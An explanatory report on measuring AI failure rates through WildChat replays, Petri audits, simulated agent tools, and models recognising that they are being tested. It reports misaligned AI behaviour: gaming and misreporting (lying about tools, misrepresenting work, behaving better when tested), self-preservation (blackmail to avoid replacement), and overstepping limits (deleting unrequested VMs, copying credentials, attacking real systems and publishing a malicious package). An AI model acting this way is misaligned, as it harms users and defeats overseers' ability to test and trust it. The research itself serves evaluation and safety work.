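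WildChat also includes automated prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses WildChat for a different purpose, describes large families of near-identical ones, for example from image-generation bots, and keeps at most five from each family. Without such a limit, a failure on one template can count hundreds of times. The larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024 because they found so many templated prompts in the later months.

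### OpenAI's comparison with live rates

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response. The average error against live rates was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× when they replayed recent private conversations. (The typical error of 1.5× given earlier for private conversations is a median, which large misses affect less.)

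This is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old and came from an unusual group of people. But simply assuming that GPT-5.4's live rates would be the same as GPT-5.2's might have done as well. By the published figures, that forecast would have been off by about 2× on average. WildChat is more useful when no live rates are public, as is usual for outsiders, or when a new model has a new fault.

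Some evidence suggests that public chat data can reveal new faults. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two of the OpenAI researchers, extended the test to five models by adding o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations about as often as in live use, although the conversations were much older than the behaviour.

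Individual forecasts could still be far off. Across the five models and 19 categories, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Forecasts from WildChat can therefore usually distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they can't reliably show which of two failures is more common when one is only twice as frequent.

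Comparisons between models were only moderately accurate. In the three-model study, results on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll ranked their five models separately for each kind of failure, and the average correlation between the WildChat and live rankings was 0.57. An evaluator could use such results to decide what to investigate next, but they are weak grounds for choosing between two similar models.

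An outsider would probably get larger errors than OpenAI did. OpenAI ran the WildChat prompts through the same safety systems as live ChatGPT and used the same grader for both. Outsiders usually reach a model through the API, without ChatGPT's instructions and safeguards. Differences in environment caused most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models, because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models.

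### Grading without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's grader reads private reasoning when it checks for dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so both studies repeated the grading without it. The table gives the average error for these categories. The columns cover different sets of models, so only the change within each column is meaningful.

| Grader's access | Williams and colleagues, three models | Sheahan and Carroll, five models |
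|---|---|---|
| With the model's reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Without it | 3.1× | 4.0× |

The loss is small on average, probably because the grader could still see the final response and, at least in the five-model study, the tool calls. If a model says it searched the web and the record contains no search, the grader can detect the false claim without seeing the reasoning. But evidence that a model was uncertain is often only in its reasoning, and hiding the reasoning made the error for concealed uncertainty about three times as large in the five-model study. The increase in the three-model study was not statistically significant, but with so few categories the test could easily have missed a real effect.

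### Larger errors for agentic failures

Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories as closest to agentic work: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that errors were about 37 times as large in these six categories as in the others.

The figure of 37 can't describe a typical forecast for these six categories of misaligned behaviour. The average error over all eight categories, including these six, was only 3.6×. The six could therefore have averaged at most about 4.5×, even if the forecasts for the other two had been perfect. The 37 may come from a calculation without the usual adjustment for counts near zero, in which case one or two tiny rates could dominate it.

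The six categories also did significantly worse on the likelihood score that OpenAI used for its preregistered tests. But that score gives more weight to common failures, and four of the six were the most common failures in live GPT-5.4 traffic. WildChat therefore probably forecasts agentic failures less well, but how much less is uncertain.

Few conversations in the sample resemble a long task in which an agent reads files, calls tools and acts on the results, which is a good reason to expect problems when using them to estimate how often agents fail. About 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The live rates in this test also came from ChatGPT, where such tasks are much rarer than in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the errors for a true agent could be even larger.

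Public records of agents at work now exist for programming. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent from popular public code repositories, including the prompts and tool calls. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions that developers chose to share, and had more than 229,000 user prompts by September 2026. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier version of *SWE-chat* with other public logs to study failures in 20,574 sessions.

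These logs could substitute for private data on coding agents, as WildChat does for chatbots, but no company appears to have compared failure rates in them with its own private rates. They also come from public software projects, so they provide little evidence about an agent that handles refunds or private company code.

### How Petri generates an audit

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models without using real conversations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. A model called the auditor then plans the scenario, writes the system prompt for the model under test, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. If an approach isn't working, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A grader then scores the transcript for traits such as deception, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them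 too readily) and cooperation with harmful requests.

One scenario tested whether a model working for a fictional company would report it on its own initiative after finding evidence of wrongdoing among routine documents. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Ordinary chat logs are unlikely to reveal this behaviour, because few users put a chatbot in that position.

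The scenario doesn't show how often such reports would happen in real companies. GPT-5's average whistleblowing score was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell below 0.05 when the researchers removed the model's explicit freedom to act independently. Which score is closer to real use depends on how companies instruct their agents, which the test doesn't measure.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once, which gave 362 transcripts per model, and three graders from three companies scored every transcript. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with each other, because their level depends on the "largely arbitrary" number of seeds that could provoke a behaviour. The people who write the seeds choose p(c) in the sum over contexts.

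The wording of the seeds also affects scores. For the new version, Anthropic made the opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous so that the scenarios would seem more realistic. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them didn't detect the opportunity. A model can therefore score lower because it failed to detect an opportunity to misbehave.

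### Two rankings that almost match

To compare the approaches, Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking check each response for any kind of misalignment without using OpenAI's list of failures, because companies differ on what they allow.

Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting order with a chart of audit scores in Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher. The essay calls the method "automated auditing" without naming Petri, and they had to infer some of the models from their release dates. Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. These two figures imply that moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

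One explanation is that models differ in some general safety trait that affects both everyday answers and behaviour in extreme scenarios. If so, inexpensive tests on ordinary prompts would provide evidence about deception or sabotage. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common, minor failures drive both scores. A model that invents facts or follows instructions carelessly would do badly on WildChat and also lose points in many of Petri's scenarios, regardless of whether it would sabotage its operator if given the chance. They don't know which explanation is right.

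Release dates could also explain much of the agreement. Newer models generally scored better than their predecessors in Anthropic's results, and the WildChat scores showed a similar trend. Any two tests on which newer models do better will produce similar rankings of models from several generations. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative.

An overall score can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 150 of Petri's seeds tested for ordinary faults and 31 for sabotage. A model that scored 0.20 on ordinary faults and 0.02 on sabotage would average 0.17. A model that scored 0.10 on both would rank as safer, although its sabotage score was five times as high. In a milder, real case from Anthropic's first Petri results, Claude Opus 3 was one of the two most sycophantic models tested but was not among the four with the worst overall scores. Comparing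 the WildChat and Petri rankings separately for each trait would help distinguish the explanations.

Even a perfect match in ranking would not make either score a failure rate. Suppose three models fail in 1, 2 and 40 of every 10,000 real conversations, and in 10%, 20% and 30% of audits. The rankings are identical, and dividing the audit rates by 1,000 gives the correct real-world rates for the first two models. For the third model, it gives 3 per 10,000 instead of 40.

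WildChat's ranking also matched the audits much better than it matched live traffic, where the average correlation was 0.57. The comparison isn't exact, because the live figure covers single categories and five OpenAI models, which are harder to rank than 11 models from several companies. But evaluators want to predict live traffic, and the 0.973 correlation with the audits doesn't measure how well WildChat does that.

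### An OpenAI model grading its competitors

GPT-5.4 might grade OpenAI's models leniently, since they share its training and OpenAI's standards for acceptable behavior. Sheahan and Carroll raise this concern and repeated the grading with o3. Only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order.

This rules out a quirk of one grader, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preference. The match with Anthropic's chart is better evidence against a strong bias. If the OpenAI grader had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, they should have ranked higher on WildChat than in the audits, but the two rankings barely differed. A small bias could still have distorted the failure rates without changing the ranking. Graders from several companies, as in Petri 2.0, would be a better check.

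### Later versions and outside tests of Petri

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, to make it independent of any AI developer. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the model inside the software used in its real deployment, with its real system prompt and tools. This should reduce errors from the environment and make it harder for the model to notice the test, but researchers still choose the scenarios, so their mix remains artificial.

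More realistic materials don't necessarily change the measured failure rate. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits became much harder to distinguish from real use, but the model under test cheated on its tasks about as often as before. Imitating WildChat has improved realism less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose single messages were hard to distinguish from WildChat's, but the audits became no more realistic when the auditor used it in long conversations.

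*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that audits can also be sensitive to the context the auditor receives. The auditor's refusals can affect the results too. In the paper's tests of compliance with harmful requests, an auditor built on GPT-5.6 refused so often that the only audits left were those in which it had a real codebase.

Graders also refuse to score some transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate the auditor's conduct in 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly about hacking or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. If graders refuse similarly when scoring the model under test, the average will leave out many of the most dangerous conversations.

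## Simulated tools for agents that act

A tester can replay a chat from its text alone. An agent's conversation also contains results from files, databases and networks, which depend on the state of the outside world at the time. Suppose a coding agent deleted three old virtual machines last month at a user's request. A new model given the same request today would find nothing to delete. The tester could reuse the recorded results instead, but if the new model began with a different command, the record would contain no result for it.

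Rebuilding the exact state is often infeasible because one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change something outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that if the tester instead lets the new model act on the live systems, the test could cause the harms it should forecast, such as leaked data or damaging changes.

Testing only what the model writes, without tools, avoids this dilemma but can give a very misleading estimate. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared two models with and without tools in 1,500 generated scenarios, using identical prompts and rules about financial transactions. Neither model broke a rule as a plain chatbot, but with tools they broke rules in up to 85% of cases. The scenarios were artificial, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about real finance agents, but a text-only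 test would have missed the problem.

### ToolEmu

The usual compromise is to simulate the tools. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released an early example, ToolEmu, in 2023 and published it in 2024. A language model receives the agent's tool call and writes a plausible result, so the agent can "send" a payment without involving a bank. A second model then searches the record for risky actions. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it flagged could really occur. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and add that even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases.

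The 68.8% is the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A failure rate also depends on the grader's recall:

true rate in the test = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

If the precision of 68.8% applied to the safest agent, its true failure rate would be 16.4% with perfect recall and 20.6% with 80% recall. But precision was probably lower for this agent because its real failures were rarer. Even a perfectly corrected rate would apply only to ToolEmu's scenarios, which concentrate on high-stakes tools.

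### Four aids for the simulator

ToolEmu's simulator had to invent the contents of every file and account. OpenAI's 2026 test gave the simulator much more to work from. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 trajectories (complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results) from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. They sampled only from tasks for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. The next model, GPT-5.5, redid the final turn of each task, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four aids:

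1. **The original trajectory.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and it can adapt that result for a similar call. It can also reproduce accidents such as a brief network failure, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. This aid helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
2. **The matching code in a container.** A container is an isolated computing environment. This one holds the code as it stood at the time, including files that the employee had not yet added to version control. The simulator can run any command that needs nothing from outside and return the real output.
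3. **A database of past tool results.** The simulator can look up calls and responses from other conversations to see what a particular tool normally returns.
4. **Read-only network access.** The simulator can check what a request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order. The discriminator mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the aids, and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

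### What a score near 50% can hide

One way to interpret these scores is to assume that the discriminator recognises some share of the simulated runs and guesses on the rest, picking the simulated run half the time. The share it recognises is then 1 − 2 × score. The table applies this formula to OpenAI's published tests, including those of an earlier simulator from the GPT-5.5 system card (April 2026) and a later one from the GPT-5.6 card (July 2026).

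| Test | Aids | Discriminator | Simulated run picked | Implied share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Trajectory and code | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 5% |
| June | None of the four | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 77% |
| June | All four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 1% |
| July | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 16% |

In July, OpenAI used the same four aids but a newer discriminator, and the simulated runs became easier to spot. The agent and the tasks had changed too, so the discriminator may not be the only cause. Still, a score of 49.5% shows only that GPT-5.4, with that prompt, could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones.

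Tuning may also partly explain the June result. Williams and colleagues had AI agents rewrite the prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator better at detecting simulation. This makes the test harder than it would be with a fixed discriminator, but it also tunes the simulator to avoid the particular signs that this discriminator detects. Because GPT-5.4 played both roles, both may miss the same signs. Human programmers, or a model from another company that had no part in the tuning, would provide a more independent check.

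The score also doesn't isolate the quality of the tools. The real ending came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated one from GPT-5.5, so the discriminator could also respond to differences between the two agents. If GPT-5.5's work looked more competent, the simulated runs might score higher even when the tool results were slightly wrong.

Rare failures are the most serious problem for this test. A score of 49.5% is expected if one simulated run in a hundred is obviously fake and the rest are perfect. If a serious failure occurs in one run in 10,000, a simulator could remove every instance and lower the score by at most 0.005 percentage points. Even with 120,000 pairs, chance would typically move the score by about 0.14 points. The discriminator test can therefore reveal a poor simulator, but a good result provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

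### Replayed and real failure rates

Comparing the failure rates themselves is more informative. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 redo its own Codex tasks with simulated tools and compared how often it misbehaved in these and the original runs. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about, within error bars" of each other. This is encouraging because errors in the environment had caused most of the largest misses in the chat forecasts.

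However, replaying the same model is the easiest case, because GPT-5.4 will often repeat calls it made the first time, and the original trajectory contains their real results. A new model that works differently will more often make calls whose results the simulator has to invent.

When failures are rare, chance variation can also hide a simulator's errors. OpenAI's monitor, the model that labels these runs, rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. In the April test, OpenAI found a level 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 120,000 runs would contain about 12 cases, but the count would usually vary between 6 and 19 by chance. A simulator that suppressed a third of these failures would produce about 8 cases,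 so the suppression could easily go unnoticed.

The best evidence about a new model comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted more level 3 actions than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the new model. The method succeeded here, but this is one comparison within one company. The prediction was also only partly a forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

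In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's other alignment tests. But if the monitor that flagged misbehaviour relied on the model's reasoning, as it did in July, part of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

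The monitor may also underrate new kinds of misbehaviour. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as level 3, it was correct 97.6% of the time. But when OpenAI removed the description of the relevant misbehaviour from its instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of known level 3 cases as level 3, though it rated 95% as at least level 2. Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4. A simulation could therefore reproduce a new failure accurately and still produce a forecast that is too low.

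### Missing errors and lasting side effects

A plausible simulated run may leave out the event that triggers a failure. In one case at OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In another case, a job couldn't read its cloud files, and the agent searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine. Both failures began when something the task needed couldn't be found or read. A simulator that showed the original three machines as present, or the files as readable, would have produced a believable run without the failure.

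*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tool results with real ones, using 50 real interactions with 14 tools from the workplace app Lark. Half of the interactions were failed calls, and the simulator received the exact state that existed before each call. Simulators based only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages instead of the server's own error codes. Code that also drew on the tools' observed behaviour scored about three times as high on two measures of textual similarity. The difference could affect safety, because an agent that learns exactly which permission it lacks may ask for it, while one that sees only "request failed" may look for a way around the problem. However, the sample averages fewer than four interactions per tool, so it can't cover most of the errors these tools produce.

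Side effects are harder to simulate because later results must agree with earlier actions. If an agent deletes a customer record in its third call, the record must still be missing in its fiftieth. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models predicted the results of programs less accurately as the number of interdependent changes grew. If a simulator handled each change correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get 200 changes in a row right 13% of the time.

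OpenAI's container largely avoids this problem for code, because the commands really change the files. It doesn't help with cloud machines, outside databases or messages to colleagues. Read-only access can show what such a system contains, but not what would have happened if the agent had changed it. The replay also covers only the final turn, so it won't show harm that appears days later, such as when someone needs a backup the agent deleted.

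### Simulated tools in production frameworks

Some testers make another part of the environment real: the framework that connects models to tools. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, which developers use in actual products. Its 580 scenarios cover areas such as customer service, email and finance. To pass, an agent had to give a correct answer and make the right tool calls in the right order. The best combination of model and framework scored 74.8%, so it failed about a quarter of the time.

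Among the stronger models, 52% to 57% of failures came from leaving out a necessary call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. Weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or kept repeating a useless call. Both kinds of model did worse with more available tools and with longer sequences of dependent steps, and the longer sequences hurt more.

The frameworks are real, but a language model wrote the tool results in advance for different combinations of inputs. In 182 of the scenarios, it added problems such as service errors, missing data or prompt injections, so these are no doubt more common in the study than in ordinary office work. Naik and colleagues also removed scenarios with several equally good solutions, because these were hard to grade consistently. Their results therefore cover a wider range of tool errors than many simulations do, but 25.2% is not a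 deployment failure rate. They also compared the three frameworks with one another rather than with live use, so the study can't show how much realism a production framework adds. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, which makes one of the three frameworks.

The study shows why a test should include the safeguards a product will have. Naik and colleagues added checks that inspect each tool call before it runs. The checks corrected 19.9% of failed runs and caused 0.5% of correct ones to fail. At those rates, the best combination's failure rate would fall from 25.2% to about 20.6%, so a test without the checks would overstate the failure rate of a product that has them by a factor of about 1.2.

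Model rankings may not carry over from one test environment to another either. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent safety benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no overall agreement and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10, which corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings. The benchmarks tested different risks, including harmful requests and prompt injection, so the environment may not be the cause. Still, a company that picks the model ranked safest on one of these benchmarks has little reason to expect it to rank safest on the others.

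*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests agents in simulated environments, proposes moving gradually towards real ones. Testers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulation, then run selected scenarios on test copies of real applications, and finally try the agent in a few monitored workflows where a person approves any consequential action. The middle step would expose the agent to the real software's errors and lasting changes without putting customers' data at risk. The last step would involve real work, but the approvals would prevent some of the failures the test is meant to count. Testers would therefore need to record what the agent tried to do as well as what it did.

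## Models that recognise a test

A simulated tool result can be accurate and still look like part of a test, and a model that recognises a test may act differently. This problem is usually called evaluation awareness, a term that covers three things: a model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, it may write in its reasoning that it is in a test, and it may behave differently as a result. Only the change in behaviour makes a measured failure rate wrong.

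Suppose a model treats a share t of test conversations as tests, and a share r of live conversations. It fails at rate q_test when it treats a conversation as a test and at rate q_real when it doesn't. If the conversations are otherwise alike, then

test failure rate − live failure rate = (t − r) × (q_test − q_real)

The bias is zero if the model is equally likely to think it is being tested in test and live conversations, or if it fails equally often whether or not it thinks so. A model that recognises every test but acts the same way everywhere therefore still gives an accurate rate. Suppose instead that a model recognises every test, mistakes 5% of live conversations for tests, and fails in 2% of the conversations it takes for tests and 4% of the others. The test then gives a failure rate of 2%, while the live rate is 3.9%.

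### How easily GPT-5.2 recognises tests

Williams and colleagues compared live ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and several traditional tests, with GPT-5.2 answering in all of them. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classed it as real use or a test. One monitor searched the answering model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Another searched for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about oversight, such as how someone might grade or monitor the work.

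| Material | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning states it is an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests that tempt a model to scheme | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests that tempt a model to cheat on its task | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Coding tests (two) | 99.5–100% | 0% | 16.9–29.1% |
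| Question-answering tests (two) | 98.9–99.9% | 0% | 0.8–1.5% |

The tests were recognisable mostly from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The live conversations that the detector misclassified as tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The similar rates for live and replayed traffic are encouraging for the replay method. With the failure rates of 2% and 4% from the example above, a gap between 5.12% and 5.38% would bias the estimate by only 0.005 percentage points. However, the detector judged each conversation separately, and it might have been able to tell replayed conversations from live ones if asked to.

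The 26.8% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests in that group, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the 15, the monitor found no statement of awareness, although the detector classed nearly every transcript as a test. A tester who relied on the model's reasoning would have concluded that the model had not recognised these eight tests.

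Artificial data caused a similar problem in computer security. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated network traffic for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to test programs that detect intruders. John McHugh criticised the exercise in 2000, partly because nobody had shown that the generated background traffic resembled real traffic. In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found artefacts in the 1999 data that let a detector separate some attacks from normal use without recognising anything about the attack. When they mixed in real traffic, the detectors they tested caught fewer attacks. The artefacts had raised the detectors' scores, just as signs of a test can raise the score of a language model that behaves better when it recognises one.

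### Recognition that the reasoning doesn't mention

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, was the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise a test. They asked nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

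Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on newer material, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three companies' model families they examined. GPT-5.4 reached 0.83, well short of GPT-5.2's almost perfect separation in OpenAI's study. The two studies used different measures, but their choice of tests and real conversations probably affected the results too, so OpenAI's figures don't mean that GPT-5.2 would recognise every test.

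Every model also judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. This difference remained even when another model rewrote as many as the last nine messages. A replay changes only the last response, so it keeps any cues that the older model's style provides.

A model's internal activity can indicate that a prompt is a test even when its written reasoning does not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models. A simple classifier applied to their internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real chats in all six, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The prompts that the classifier rated most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a comment about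 testing. The classifier may have detected differences in topic or style that the models never used, so its results are weaker evidence of hidden awareness than they first appear.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, provide a clearer demonstration. They trained models to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often in apparent tests than in apparent real use. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The gap between the two settings was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. A model can therefore keep behaving differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't detectably mention them. The result doesn't show that ordinary models do this, because the researchers trained the habit into these models.

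Developers use stated awareness as a check anyway, because it is easy to measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions testing in safety tests and in responses to deployment prompts. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak test, where Beam sometimes wrote that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developers think this may help it resist the attempt, so a high rate doesn't always mean the test is flawed. Heidari and colleagues, however, mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said too often that it was being tested.

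### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. o3's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the task looked like an alignment test, and the researchers found causal evidence that recognising a test made covert actions less common. Some of the fall may therefore be due to recognition, in which case the rate in real use would be higher than 0.4%.

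In a later post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI traced where o3's awareness came from. During training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 stated its awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the later training cut misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% and reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or to leave its reasoning about oversight unwritten. If it learned to leave that reasoning unwritten, the 0.7% could greatly understate misbehaviour in settings where the model expects no monitoring.

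Other experiments manipulate models' awareness of being tested more directly. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more in some scenarios that offered it a tempting opportunity. Both results suggest that tests can underestimate failure rates. But a model may react more strongly to being told about a test than to suspecting one, and changing its internal activity can have side effects.

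Comparisons without an intervention are harder to interpret. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed awareness of being tested and in 39% of the others. The more obviously dangerous tasks may have made the model both more suspicious and more cautious. Even if awareness caused the whole difference and appeared in a third of episodes, the overall unsafe rate would be 34% instead of 39%, which is too low by a factor of only about 1.15.

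Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In one *SayDo* episode, the model suspected that it was in a simulated test and considered that the correct response might be to refuse. It then guessed that it was probably expected to follow the instruction to pour, and poured. OpenAI likewise found that models could correctly identify an alignment test but be wrong about which behaviour it rewarded.

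The three parts of evaluation awareness don't have to increase together, either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that recognising a test and behaving differently in it were only weakly related in open models, although its detailed analysis of behaviour covers a single model. A high recognition score is a reason to check whether a model behaves differently in tests, but testers can't use the score to determine how large the correction should be.

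### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known example of a model behaving differently depending on its stated view of the situation comes from Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiment of June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the main version, they told the model to promote American interests. It then read that an executive with different goals would have it replaced at 5 p.m. that day, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. Rates for the other models ranged from zero to 96%.

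In another experiment, Anthropic added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The table shows the results of 500 runs.

| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not given |

The blackmail rate was more than eight times as high when the model said the situation was real as when it said it was being tested. Anthropic concludes that its tests may underestimate how often models would blackmail in less artificial settings, but warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions. The model might also be more likely to describe the situation as real in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail.

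The notice is stronger evidence than this split because the researchers controlled it. With the notice, the blackmail rate was at most 30%, even counting every run without a conclusion as blackmail. Without it, the rate was 96%, or 86% in a version with no conflict over goals. Assuming the rest of the prompt was the same, raising the possibility of a test prevented most of the blackmail. Anthropic suggests that models may act as if a scenario is real unless something prompts them to question it. If so, the 96% is not mainly a reaction to being tested, though it still applies only to this scenario.

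### Why 96% is not a blackmail rate in deployment

Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models. They implied that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody could overrule the executive in time. They also mentioned the affair and the replacement close together in a short set of emails, which may have suggested to the model that it should use the information. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. Adding three rules, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

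In the sum over contexts from the first section, the experiment measures q(c) for a single context but not p(c), how common that context is. If an email agent met this dilemma in one task in a million, the scenario would contribute about one case of blackmail per million tasks. At one task in a billion, it would contribute a thousandth as many. The test would give 96% in both cases, so it shows only that a widely used model could choose blackmail.

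When Anthropic published the experiment, it said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments of its own or other companies' models. It considered the exact scenarios unlikely but expected similar ones to become more likely as companies used agents more widely. The lack of known cases suggests that blackmail was rare, but it doesn't establish a rate, because nobody had checked a known number of deployed agents for it. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Those scenarios are now famous, so newer models may also recognise them more easily.

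### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In cybersecurity tests in 2026, models made the opposite error and attacked real systems while describing them as part of an exercise. In an assessment updated on September 10, 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake meant that they did. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated.

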